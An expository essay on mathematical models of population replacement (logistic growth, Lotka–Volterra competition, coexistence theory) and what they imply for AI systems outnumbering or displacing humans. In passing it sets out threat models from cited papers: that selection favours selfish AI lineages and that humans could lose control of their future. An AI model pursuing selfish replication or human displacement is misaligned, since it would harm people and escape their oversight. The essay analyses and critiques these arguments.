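# Mathematical models of how one population replaces another, and what they imply for AI

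## What it means for one population to replace another

Population replacement happens when one group of organisms, people or machines takes the place of another. Ecologists use mathematical models to study competing species, and geneticists use them to study the spread of a gene variant. Archaeologists have simulated the best-known case, the disappearance of the Neanderthals after modern humans reached Europe. Economists model how a new technology replaces an old one, as tractors replaced working horses.

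A recurring claim in much of this work is that a small advantage, if steady, is enough for one population to replace another completely, because growth compounds. An advantage of a fraction of a percent per generation is hard to notice over a few generations but becomes overwhelming over a few thousand. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that companies and governments will keep and copy the AI systems that compete best, that this selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and that humans could lose control of their future as a result.

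The arithmetic behind the claim is correct, but it proves less than the word "replacement" suggests.

### Growth rate, carrying capacity and generation time

The growth rate, r, is the rate at which a population grows per member and per unit of time when nothing limits it. A population of size N then grows as

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt),

where N₀ is the starting size and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth. A town of 10,000 people with r = 0.02 per year gains about 200 people in the first year and doubles every 35 years, and it would double just as fast if it had ten million.

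Growth can also be expressed as the factor by which the population multiplies in each period, which equals e^r. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes this factor, which biologists call the Wrightian fitness, from r, the Malthusian fitness. When growth is slow, r is close to the proportional rise per period, so r = 0.02 per year means a rise of 2.02% a year. The difference matters when growth is fast. At r = 0.7 per year, the population about doubles every year, a rise of about 100% rather than 70%.

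No population grows exponentially for long. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published an equation in which growth slows as the environment fills up:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K).

K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which growth stops because the environment can support no more. If an island can feed 1,000 deer and r = 0.2 per year, a herd of 10 grows at almost 20% a year, a herd of 500 grows at 10%, and a herd of 1,000 stays the same size. A herd of 1,200 shrinks. This pattern is called logistic growth. Plotted over time, the size of a small herd follows an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. K depends on the island as well as the deer, since more pasture would raise it.

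Generation time, T, is the average time between the birth of a parent and the birth of its offspring:

T = (sum of the parent's ages at each birth) / (number of births).

Generation time, T, is the average age at which a parent has children. It is 27 years for a woman who has children at 22, 26 and 33. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the length of one cycle of training and deployment. Multiplying the exponential growth rate per year, r, by T gives the growth per generation. If r is 0.02 per year and T is 27 years, growth per generation is 0.54, so each generation is about 1.7 times (e^0.54) the size of the last.

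### The ratio of two populations

Now take two populations, A and B, which both grow exponentially. The logarithm of A's size is ln A₀ + r_A × t, and the logarithm of B's size is ln B₀ + r_B × t. Subtracting one from the other gives

ln(A/B) = ln(A₀/B₀) + (r_A − r_B) × t.

The logarithm of the ratio of two populations changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. Only this difference matters, so growth rates of 3% and 1% change the ratio by the same factor as 12% and 10%, or −1% and −3%. Any positive difference, if it lasts, will eventually push the ratio past any given number. A difference of 0.001 per year, too small to notice in a lifetime, multiplies the ratio by 2.7 every thousand years.

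The same relation holds when growth rates vary. At any moment, the logarithm of A's size changes at a rate of (1/A) × dA/dt, which is A's current growth rate per member, and likewise for B. The logarithm of the ratio therefore always changes at a rate equal to the difference between these two growth rates, whatever they depend on. This is true by definition, so the only uncertainty is whether the difference will last.

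A's share of the total follows directly:

A/(A + B) = 1 / (1 + (B₀/A₀) × e^(−(r_A − r_B)t)).

A population's share also follows an S-shaped curve over time. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) makes this point for gene variants. The curve has the same mathematical form as Verhulst's, but it flattens because a share cannot exceed 100%, and both populations may still be growing without limit. An S-curve in data on shares is therefore not evidence that either population has reached a carrying capacity.

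Chevin's main criticism is that people measure an advantage by dividing growth rates when they should subtract them. Rates of 2% and 1% a year have the same two-to-one ratio as rates of 20% and 10%, but the difference between the second pair is ten times as large, so the takeover is ten times as fast. Of nine published studies that Chevin reviewed, six reported only ratios, from which a reader could not recover the speed of selection.

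Whether the advantage is steady has to be tested, because growth rates measured separately do not always predict what happens when two populations are mixed. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* reports a direct test in which experimenters grew drug-resistant and drug-sensitive cancer cells, both separately and mixed together, without the drug, and counted them over a month. The resistant cells lost ground in the mixture at roughly the pace that the separate growth rates predicted. But another batch of resistant cells, which had already spent months away from the drug, did substantially worse in the mixture than its growth rate when grown separately had suggested.

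Crowding can also eliminate a growth advantage. In one of Chevin's simulations, two types multiply by 1.09 and 1.08 per generation while there is room, and both have a carrying capacity of 100,000. As the population nears that size, both types' growth slows to a halt and the difference between their growth rates shrinks towards zero. The faster type's share of the population rises at first, then levels off.

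### Losing share and losing members

If the difference persists, B's share of the total shrinks. People use "replaced" both for this loss of share and for a decline in numbers, in which B's own size falls, in the limit to zero.

If populations A and B each start with a million members, and A grows at 3% a year while B grows at 1%, B will make up about one in 3,000 of the combined population after 400 years. B will also have 55 times as many members as it started with, and A need not have harmed any of them.

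B's numbers fall only if its own growth rate drops below zero, which a shared limit can cause. Suppose A and B live off the same land, and every million inhabitants, of either kind, lower both annual growth rates by 0.01 percentage points. B stops growing when the total population reaches 100 million. A keeps growing until the total reaches 300 million, and this further growth pushes B's growth rate below zero.

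| Year | B's share, in both cases | B's numbers with no limit | B's numbers with a shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 100 | 12% | 2.7 million | 2.5 million |
| 200 | 1.8% | 7.4 million | 3.1 million |
| 300 | 0.25% | 20 million | 0.7 million |
| 400 | 0.03% | 55 million | 0.1 million |

B's share is exactly the same in both cases, because the limit on land lowers both growth rates by the same amount and the difference between them stays at two percentage points. Without a limit, B ends up larger than ever, but with the shared limit it peaks at about 3.5 million after some 170 years and then declines toward extinction. These two outcomes can't be told apart from the shares alone. Similarly, a forecast that AI systems will one day make up 99.9% of some total is compatible with either a growing human population or a dying one.

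A might also harm B directly, by killing its members or spoiling what they live on. B shrinks only if these losses exceed its own growth, which in this example is one percent a year. Lo and Zhao (2026) model the human population this way in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. Human growth is a standalone rate, assumed to be positive, plus an effect of AI activity that can be positive or negative and gets stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. Relative abundance and human numbers are separate quantities in their equations, so AI can come to outnumber people enormously whether the human population rises or falls.

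Lastly, B may depend on something that disappears once A is there. Farmers who had bought tractors stopped breeding horses, even though tractors did not compete with horses for hay. For people, the obvious candidate is income. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a scenario in which digital minds are produced until their wages only just cover the cost of making and running them. If natural resources have become scarce by then, that wage may be less than a human being needs to survive. This scenario involves a shared limit on resources as well as lost income, and it assumes that people have little to live on besides wages. Shulman and Bostrom say that redistribution would become a matter of life and death in such a world.

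### Counting AI systems, and how fast they multiply

Applying any of these formulas to AI requires deciding what counts as a member of the population. A commercial model may run as thousands of simultaneous copies, and models differ greatly in size, so counting models or copies would give odd results. Lo and Zhao count computing power instead. They define an AI instance as the amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a chosen reference model, so a larger model counts as several instances. The AI population is all the AI instances running at a given time. If a company switches to a model that needs eight times the computing power and runs as many copies as before, its AI population grows eightfold. If engineers get twice the work out of the same chips, the population stays the same. This definition makes AI growth measurable but leaves out how capable each instance is. Instances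 that share an inherited design or behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage.

The question matters for AI in particular because AI populations could grow so quickly. Raising a person takes nearly two decades, while software can be copied exactly and almost instantly if there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that population changes that would take several centuries among humans could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. The need for hardware is an important condition, because under Lo and Zhao's definition the AI population grows only when more computing power is used to run AI, and somebody has to build the chips and supply the electricity. Shulman and Bostrom expect the amount of hardware to grow quickly as long as its output covers the cost of making it, until some other constraint limits growth.

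The argument also depends on generation time. Hendrycks writes that what matters for natural selection is the number of generations that pass, not absolute time, and that millions or billions of AI generations could fit into one human lifetime. That figure comes from a scenario he labels hypothetical, in which AI systems rewrite their own code as fast as the hardware allows. Lo and Zhao count today's cycle from training to deployment as a generation and put it at three months to a year, compared with 25 to 30 years for a human generation. At three months per cycle, an 80-year lifetime contains 320 AI generations. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so anyone who argues from "many generations" should say which one they mean.

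Even if an AI generation lasts three months, a small advantage per generation compounds much faster than it would in humans. Suppose one AI lineage has a 1% advantage over another per generation. Over 25 years, or 100 generations, this multiplies the ratio of the two lineages by 2.7. For two human groups with the same advantage, the ratio would shift by only 1%, because 25 years is about one human generation. A comparison of AI with humans should therefore use the difference between their growth rates per year, so that both are measured on the same timescale.

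The models themselves address where those growth rates come from and whether the difference between them lasts. Ecological models derive the rates from crowding and shared resources, starting with the pair of linked logistic equations that Cinvestav Monterrey's *Competitive Lotka-Volterra Model* sets out in textbook form. Genetic models add chance and inheritance. Archaeologists and demographers work with migration, fertility and how culture is passed down, while economists work with the cost of competing technologies. Other models cover open conflict and populations that need each other.

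## The Lotka–Volterra competition model and competitive exclusion

Verhulst's logistic equation describes one population that slows its own growth as it fills its environment. In 1926 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra extended it to two species that compete for the same food, and the American scientist Alfred Lotka took the analysis further in 1932. Ecologists still use their model as a starting point for thinking about competition. In this model, the growth rate r affects which species wins much less than one might expect.

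### The two equations

Let A and B stand for the current sizes of two populations. Then

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − (A + α_AB × B)/K_A)

dB/dt = r_B × B × (1 − (B + α_BA × A)/K_B).

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. r_A and r_B are their growth rates when nothing limits them, and K_A and K_B are the carrying capacities of each population living alone. The competition coefficient α_AB is how much one member of B slows A's growth, compared with one extra member of A, and α_BA is defined the same way for A's effect on B. If α_AB is 0.5, two members of B slow A's growth as much as one extra member of A does. If both coefficients are zero, the model reduces to two separate logistic equations.

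In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow zoologist Gause describes the environment as having K_A places for members of A, and α_AB as the number of those places that each member of B occupies. The coefficient is zero if the two species live in entirely different ways, and close to 1 if they use the same things in similar amounts. It is large if members of B eat a lot or produce a lot of waste, so an inefficient competitor can do more harm per head than an efficient one.

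### The four outcomes

A stops growing when A + α_AB × B = K_A. On a graph with A on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, this is a line from K_A on the horizontal axis to K_A/α_AB on the vertical one. Below the line A grows, and above it A shrinks. B has its own line of zero growth, from K_B on the vertical axis to K_B/α_BA on the horizontal one. If the lines don't cross, the population with the outer line replaces the other, because between the two lines it grows while the other shrinks. If the lines cross, both populations can hold steady at the crossing point, but they may not return there after a disturbance.

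The cases differ in whether a few members of each population can increase in an environment filled by the other. If B has filled the environment, it has K_B members. A few arriving members of A take up almost no room themselves, so they increase if α_AB × K_B < K_A, or equivalently α_AB < K_A/K_B. By the same reasoning, a few members of B can increase in an environment full of A if α_BA < K_B/K_A. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes.

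| B's effect on A | A's effect on B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| α_AB < K_A/K_B | α_BA > K_B/K_A | A wins, B dies out |
| α_AB > K_A/K_B | α_BA < K_B/K_A | B wins, A dies out |
| α_AB < K_A/K_B | α_BA < K_B/K_A | Both survive |
| α_AB > K_A/K_B | α_BA > K_B/K_A | One dies out, usually the one that starts behind |

When two populations coexist in this model, each is smaller than it would be alone. If both carrying capacities are 1,000 and both coefficients are 0.5, the populations settle at 667 each, so a population that was alone loses a third of its members when the other arrives. The loss can be much larger. If K_A is 10,000, K_B is 1,000, α_AB is 0.5 and α_BA is 0.09, both populations survive, but B falls from 1,000 members to about 105. Multiplying the two conditions for coexistence shows that α_AB × α_BA must be less than 1. Roughly, each population has to limit its own growth more than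 it limits its rival's, which ecologists call a niche difference.

### Why faster growth is not enough

Neither r_A nor r_B appears in the table. Each multiplies the whole right-hand side of its equation, so it affects how fast the population changes but not whether it grows or shrinks.

Suppose both coefficients are 1, K_A is 800 and K_B is 1,000, and A multiplies a hundred times as fast as B. A grows quickly to almost 800 while B is still rare. But B can grow until the total reaches 1,000, so it keeps increasing slowly. Once the total passes 800, A starts to shrink. B eventually replaces A completely, no matter how fast A multiplies.

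This is consistent with the earlier example of two populations on the same land, in which the one growing at 3% a year outcompeted the one growing at 1%. Crowding lowered both growth rates by the same amount, so the population with the higher r also had the higher K, and it won because of its higher K.

The growth rate r can change the winner only in the fourth case. Cinvestav Monterrey describes a dividing line on the graph for this case. A takes over from any starting point on one side of the line, and B from any on the other. The ratio of the growth rates affects where the line runs. Suppose both carrying capacities are 1,000, both competition coefficients are 1.5, and A starts with 10 members and B with 20. If they grow equally fast, B stays ahead and wins. If A grows three times as fast, it occupies much of the environment first, passing 700 before B reaches 100, and from then on B shrinks.

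An AI population therefore does not replace a human one just because it can double in a day. In the model, humans die out only if α_BA × K_A exceeds K_B. Here α_BA is how much one AI instance slows human population growth compared with one extra person, K_A is the number of AI instances that the available hardware and energy can support, and K_B is the number of people that the Earth can support. The condition means that a full AI population would use up more of what human growth depends on than a full human population does. It does not depend on how AI instances are counted, because defining an instance as half as much computing power doubles K_A and halves α_BA. Nobody has measured α_BA or K_A, and the model assumes that all three quantities stay constant, although AI could raise K_B.

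### How long exclusion takes

Let both carrying capacities be 1,000. A's effect on B is 1.1, B's effect on A is 0.9, and r_B is 0.02 per year. A wins, because 0.9 is less than 1 and 1.1 is more than 1. Near the end A has almost 1,000 members and B has very few, so B's growth rate is

0.02 × (1 − 1.1 × 1,000/1,000) = −0.002 per year.

B shrinks by about 0.2% a year. At that rate, it takes ln(1,000)/0.002, or about 3,450 years, to fall from 1,000 members to 1. If A has the same r and starts with a single member among 1,000 of B, it first takes another 3,450 years to match B's numbers, so the whole replacement takes almost 7,000 years.

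If A grew faster, the first stage would be shorter, but B's decline would take almost as long. Even if A could fill every free place instantly, B would take about 3,400 years to fall from 1,000 to 1, because B's rate of decline depends on r_B and on how crowded B is. If K_A were 10,000 instead of 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the greater crowding would make B shrink at a rate of 0.2 per year near the end, and the same fall would take about 35 years.

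The formula also implies, oddly, that a higher r_B makes B disappear sooner. This is because the model multiplies everything by r, so a population that grows fast in an empty environment also shrinks fast in a crowded one. This assumption is doubtful for humans, because you can't predict much about how fast people die in bad times from how fast they have children in good ones.

### Gause's experiments

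Gause tested the equations on single-celled organisms, starting with one species at a time. He put five *Paramecium caudatum* into each of several small tubes holding half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted them every day for six days. The numbers levelled off at about 375 per tube towards the fourth day. The counts closely matched a logistic curve with r = 2.309 per day, a rate that means roughly tenfold growth a day when the tube is nearly empty.

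He then grew species in pairs. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the results, describes three *Paramecium* species in tubes of medium with bacteria and yeast. Each species' population reached a stable size when it grew alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*, probably because *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast. In the model's terms, the first pair had high competition coefficients and the second pair had low ones.

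The winner also depended on conditions. *P. caudatum* was ahead of *P. aurelia* at first but lost later, and Gause could get *P. caudatum* to survive by changing the food and water. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. They concluded that *P. caudatum* has the advantage where using food quickly is decisive. A species can thus have the higher r and still cope worse with crowding, so the model needs separate parameters for growth rate and the effect of crowding.

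Gause knew that an equation may fit a growth curve without revealing what controls the growth, so in his yeast experiments he also directly measured the factors that limited growth. He reports that this physiological measurement agreed completely with the value he calculated from the logistic equation, and that the equations for two species also held in his experiments. This is stronger evidence than the curve for *P. caudatum* alone, since two independent methods gave the same answer. However, it comes from very simple organisms, which Gause chose for their huge populations, short generations and nearly uniform birth rates. He expected enormous difficulties with anything more complicated.

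### The exclusion principle and the charge of circularity

*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) summarizes the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that don't interbreed occupy exactly the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the slower one eventually dies out. Hardin, a biologist, added that in practice biologists take the difference in growth rates for granted, because no two real populations multiply at exactly the same rate.

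Hardin illustrates this with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money, but if they start out equal, it takes about 70,000 years for the ratio of their savings to reach 1,000 to 1.

In Hardin's third condition, "multiplies faster" has to mean faster under the crowded conditions that both populations face. A higher r isn't enough, because in the Lotka–Volterra equations crowding can affect one population more than the other, and the one with the higher r can lose. In Hardin's bank example, the higher interest rate does decide the outcome, because the bank takes the same fraction from both depositors and they differ only in their interest rates.

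The equations do lead to Hardin's conclusion when two populations live on a single shared food, the case Volterra studied. Suppose each member of A eats twice as much as each member of B. One A then takes the place of two Bs, so α_BA is 2, and one B takes the place of half an A, so α_AB is 0.5. Their product is 1, and it would be 1 for any other ratio of appetites. Coexistence requires a product below 1, so one population must die out, except in the unlikely event of an exact tie. The survivor is the population that can maintain itself on less food, which ecologists describe as having the lower R*.

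Outside the mathematics, the exclusion principle is hard to disprove. If two similar species live together and one dies out, a believer counts this as confirmation, and if both survive, the believer concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way. Hardin quotes three ecologists who had already warned of "a circular process". He accepts the point but replies that scientists don't test laws one at a time. Under Newton's first law, a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it, and because of gravity no body ever does. An observer who looked only at that law could explain away every curved path by pointing to a force. Physicists test the whole system of laws together, and Hardin regards the exclusion principle as one part of a larger ecological theory that was still incomplete. He considers it useful because biologists who accept it have to explain every apparent case of coexistence.

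A few months later, in a reply in the same journal titled *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), Cole called the principle a "trite maxim" and warned that it could lead people to neglect important evidence.

Hardin's comparison with Newton is only partly convincing. Physicists can calculate the force on a planet from the masses around it before they look at its path. The exclusion principle needs a similar measure of how far two species differ, one that does not rely on whether they coexisted. Unlike the slogan alone, the Lotka–Volterra equations offer one, because a researcher can estimate K and α in some experiments and use them to make a testable prediction of the winner in others. Hardin describes experiments in which Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together for more than a decade. One species always died out, as the principle requires, but which one varied even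 when the experimenters tried to hold conditions constant.

Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, argue that the classical model describes aggression, because one population actively removes the other. In their alternative model, populations affect each other only by using up resources, and all of them always survive. But this result depends on assuming that a population's carrying capacity never reaches zero as resources run down, and that a rare population always grows, however little is left. Real organisms need some minimum to stay alive. Garvey and Fowler also acknowledge that other resource-based models reduce to the classical equations if the resource adjusts quickly. Exclusion can therefore result from either starvation or violence, and the value of α does not distinguish between them.

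### Models of AI and human labour

Lotka and Volterra also wrote equations for predators and prey, in which one side gains from the other instead of both losing. Two attempts to apply their work to AI and human labour end up with a predator–prey relationship.

Idrisi, Geteye and Shanmugasundaram (2024), in *Modeling the Complex Interplay*, treat jobs as the prey and AI as the predator. With J for the number of jobs and A for the level of AI technology, their equations are

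dJ/dt = rJ − aJA

dA/dt = −sA + bJA.

Without AI, the number of jobs, J, grows exponentially at rate r. Without jobs, the amount of AI, A, decays at rate s. The coefficient a determines how fast AI destroys jobs, and b determines how strongly jobs stimulate AI development. Jobs and AI both stay constant when J = s/b and A = r/a. From any other starting point with some jobs and some AI, they cycle. AI spreads while jobs are plentiful and destroys many of them, then declines for lack of jobs, and jobs recover. Small cycles last 2π/√(rs) years, which is about 140 years if r is 2% and s is 10% a year.

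Idrisi and colleagues used no data, so there is no fit to assess. Their equations also rule out permanent replacement, the very point in dispute, because AI in the model cannot persist without human jobs. The paper distinguishes futures by whether r is larger or smaller than a, but r is a rate per year and a is a rate per year per unit of AI, so which is larger depends on the units used to measure AI.

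Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, fitted a general version of the equations, in which each side can help or harm the other, to Chinese data for 2016 to 2023. They modelled two pairs: AI capital with physical capital, and AI capital with labour. They measured AI capital by the funding that AI companies raised, which grew from 15.4 billion to 213.7 billion yuan. They measured physical capital by total investment in fixed assets, and labour by the urban wage bill, which is the average wage times the number of people employed. In both fits, AI capital has the role of the prey in a predator–prey model, because it increases investment and the wage bill, while they slightly reduce its growth. The fitted curves differ from the data by 1% to 6% on average.

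This close match is weak evidence for the model. Eight years of data give only seven year-to-year changes for fitting each equation's three adjustable numbers. Wang and Hu used every year for the fit, leaving none to test a prediction. They report R² values, a standard measure of fit, above 0.99, but they fitted the ratio of each year's value to the next one's without an intercept. In such regressions, R² usually measures errors against zero instead of the average. For physical capital, the ratio stays between 0.94 and 0.98, so a formula that gave the same number every year would also score close to 1 on that measure.

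The estimates are hard to believe. The fitted growth rate for labour implies that China's wage bill would increase 88-fold in a year if nothing limited it, but it actually grew by about 10% a year. The model therefore fits eight years of growth without identifying what caused it. Wang and Hu attribute the stable balance in their model to Chinese policy, but the equations contain no policy variable.

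The model makes one prediction that newer data could refute. In the two fits, AI capital settles at 198 billion and 187 billion yuan, both below its 2023 level, so funding should have started to fall after that year. Even if it did, that would not show what happens to workers, because total wages can rise while the number of people employed falls.

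## When competitors coexist

Dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in lakes and seas, can live side by side in the same water. Nearly all need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and much the same other elements, and in summer these nutrients are scarce. According to the exclusion principle, one species should displace the rest. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked why this doesn't happen.

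His main answer was that conditions change before any species can win. In a laboratory culture, one species replaces another long before the environment changes. Birds and mammals replace each other so slowly that the winner has to cope with the full range of conditions. Algae, with generations of days or weeks, fall in between, so the season that favours one species ends before that species has taken over.

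Hutchinson pointed out that if changing conditions alone decided the competition, bad luck should eliminate some species, yet the sediments of Linsley Pond in Connecticut show the same common algae persisting for centuries or millennia. Something seems to help a species recover when it becomes rare. He also suggested that some algae live on vitamins that others release, and that predators hold some species back, but he doubted that these effects could explain how tens of species coexist in the open ocean.

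### Invasion when rare

The ecologist Peter Chesson set out a theory of coexistence based on this recovery in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). Under its basic test, called invasion when rare, both species survive if a few members of each can increase in an environment that the other has filled. The same test distinguishes the four outcomes of the Lotka–Volterra model.

Let x = α_AB × K_B/K_A be the fraction of A's room that a full population of B uses up, and y = α_BA × K_A/K_B the fraction of B's room that a full population of A uses up. A can invade if x is below 1, and B can invade if y is below 1. Chesson's theory combines x and y into two other numbers:

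niche overlap: ρ = √(xy) = √(α_AB × α_BA)

fitness ratio: κ_A/κ_B = √(y/x) = (K_A/K_B) × √(α_BA/α_AB).

The overlap ρ measures how strongly the two populations limit each other compared with how strongly they limit themselves. It is 0 if at least one of them has no effect on the other, and 1 if they compete for exactly the same things. The niche difference is 1 − ρ. The fitness ratio measures how one-sided the competition is. Since x equals ρ divided by the fitness ratio, and y equals ρ multiplied by it, both are below 1 exactly when

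ρ < κ_A/κ_B < 1/ρ.

The stronger competitor can be up to 1.25 times as fit as the weaker one without eliminating it when ρ = 0.8, and up to 5 times as fit when ρ = 0.2.

Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, gives a formula for κ when animals eat several kinds of food. It is the most food a species can harvest minus what it needs to maintain itself, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to the food supply. A fitter species harms a rival only to the extent that they eat the same food.

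Coexistence can still involve a large decline in numbers. The weaker population settles at (1 − y)/(1 − ρ²) of the size it would have alone. Overlap must be much lower for it to keep most of its members than for it to survive. In the earlier example where B fell from 1,000 members to about 105, ρ was 0.21 and the fitness ratio was 4.2, just under the limit of 4.7.

| Fitness ratio | ρ below which the weaker population survives | ρ at which it keeps 90% of its numbers |
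|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

### How similar competitors can be

In 1967 Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed that there is a limit to how similar coexisting species can be, which they called limiting similarity. Suppose two birds eat seeds of various sizes, and each bird's diet follows a bell curve around its favourite size. If the curves have the same width w (one standard deviation) and their peaks are a distance d apart, then

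ρ = e^(−d²/(4w²)).

When the peaks are one width apart, ρ is 0.78, and one bird can be up to 1.28 times as fit as the other and still coexist with it. At half that distance the limit drops to 1.06, and at twice that distance it rises to 2.7. The more similar two species are, the more evenly matched they have to be. This calculation gives no sharp minimum distance, and ecologists have largely given up looking for a universal limit on similarity.

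Competitors' diets can also differ in ways that are easy to miss, such as the age of the prey they eat. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, model two populations that consume the same resource, such as two predators of one prey species. Both can survive if one predator concentrates on young prey and the other on adults. Stable coexistence is impossible if their preferences across ages are proportional, meaning that one predator hunts prey of every age more intensively than the other by the same factor.

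### Stabilising coexistence or only slowing exclusion

Chesson distinguishes stabilising mechanisms, which reduce niche overlap, from equalising mechanisms, which bring the fitness ratio closer to 1. Equalising mechanisms can help meet the condition for coexistence, but *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) points out that they are not sufficient alone.

Suppose ρ is 1, A is 1.1 times as fit as B, and r_B is 0.02 per year. Once A has filled the environment, B takes about 3,450 years to shrink by a factor of 1,000, as in the earlier example of slow exclusion. If an equalising mechanism lowers the fitness ratio to 1.01, the same decline takes about 34,500 years, but B still dies out. If a stabilising mechanism instead lowers ρ to 0.9 and leaves the ratio at 1.1, B survives indefinitely, though at only 5% of the size it would reach alone.

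A predator can have an equalising or a stabilising effect. If it kills members of the dominant species at a constant rate, that species needs more food to replace its losses, which lowers its κ and so is equalising. The effect is stabilising if the predator eats mainly one species and multiplies as that species becomes common, because the species then limits its own growth by feeding more predators, and predation eases when it becomes rare.

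Ecologists have also studied the extreme case where all species are equally fit and overlap completely. In this neutral theory, nothing helps a rare species recover, and population sizes change at random until species die out. New species and immigrants replace the lost ones. Chesson notes that neutral models have reproduced the numbers of common and rare species in some very diverse communities, but that many of their other predictions have failed.

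### Good years and empty patches

Changing conditions can stabilise coexistence, though not quite in the way Hutchinson suggested. Chesson and Robert Warner described one mechanism, the storage effect, in 1981. In one example, two species of reef fish, A and B, need territories. Each year a tenth of the adults die, and larvae of both species fill the vacant territories by lottery. An adult produces four times as many larvae in a good year as in a bad one, and A's good years are B's bad years.

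Suppose A holds almost all the territories. In a good year for B, each adult B has four times as many larvae as each adult A, so each adult B gains 0.4 territories on average. A tenth of B's adults die, so B grows by 30%. In the following bad year, each adult B gains only 0.025 territories and B shrinks by 7.5%. Over the two years B grows by 20%, and A would recover in the same way if it became rare. Long-lived adults "store" the gains of good years. If every adult died each year, B would quadruple in the good year, fall to a quarter in the bad one and end up where it started. B would then die out if it had even a slight average disadvantage, so changing conditions alone are not enough for coexistence.

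Competitors can also coexist when the stronger competitor is slower to colonise new space. On the shore in southern California, green algae and barnacles quickly settle on a freshly overturned boulder, but red algae eventually take over if the boulder is not disturbed again. In a simple model of this trade-off, the stronger competitor immediately displaces the weaker one from any patch it reaches, and the weaker species survives by reaching empty patches first.

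Suppose storms clear a fraction m = 0.1 of patches each year, and the stronger species would colonise c₁ = 0.2 new patches per occupied patch per year if none of its own kind were in the way. It then ends up occupying half of all patches. The weaker species can persist only if its own colonisation rate exceeds c₁²/m, which is 0.4 here. If storms become half as frequent, this threshold doubles to 0.8. Without storms, the stronger species fills every patch.

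### Tests in fields and laboratories

Ecologists tested the theory on ten annual plants that grow on serpentine soil in California. They measured how neighbours affected each plant's seed production, then calculated how the community would develop if every species limited its rivals as much as itself. Growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude, and in the calculation a sage, *Salvia columbariae*, made up 99.9% of the community after 15 years, or 29 years by another method.

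The ecologists also removed the effect of niche differences from some field plots by resowing them each year in the proportions that the model predicted without those differences. In other plots, the plants' actual seed production determined the proportions. After two generations, diversity was more than 50% higher in the plots with niche differences. This comparison depends partly on the model, which determined what the ecologists sowed in the first set of plots. In a more direct test, they varied how common each species was and found that species grew faster when rare.

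Whether competitors can coexist may depend on the weather. *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions* reports a field experiment in which six pairs of plant species met the condition for coexistence under normal rainfall, but only two did under drought. These are predictions from measured competition, not observations of species surviving together for many generations.

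*An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* compares predictions from coexistence theory with what happened to the fruit fly *Drosophila pallidifrons* in containers that researchers gradually warmed. The theory predicted the time of extinction to within about two generations, even though the experiment violated many of the theory's assumptions. However, the flies could not recolonise a container after dying out by chance, which probably made extinction faster than it would be in nature.

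A laboratory study of yeast and bacteria, *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, found that fitness differences explained 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, while niche differences explained only 8.5%. The researchers used the same invasion experiments to calculate niche overlap and to measure the strength of coexistence, so even the 8.5% may partly reflect shared measurement error.

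A deeper problem is that niche and fitness differences may not be separate. *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) derives both from models of species consuming resources and finds that changing one almost always changes the other. For example, a bird that adds a new seed to its diet overlaps less with its rival but also gets more food, so its fitness changes too. A change that reduces overlap can therefore make coexistence harder if it increases the fitness difference enough.

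In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) complain that ecologists often invoke the theory without measuring its quantities. The paper that introduced a version of the storage effect for environments that vary from place to place had more than 350 citations, but Barabás and colleagues knew of only one published study that had used its methods to measure the effect. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* recommends that researchers state exactly what they mean by coexistence and check their predictions against independent experiments, because no single measure is always right.

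### People and AI

For people, the important test is whether a small human population could grow in a world that AI had already filled, though failing it would not prove that humans must die out. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (2026) describes competition in an environment that varies from place to place, where a species may be unable to invade when rare but can persist if it starts above a certain number. Humans start with billions, so they might persist in a world where a few survivors could not recover.

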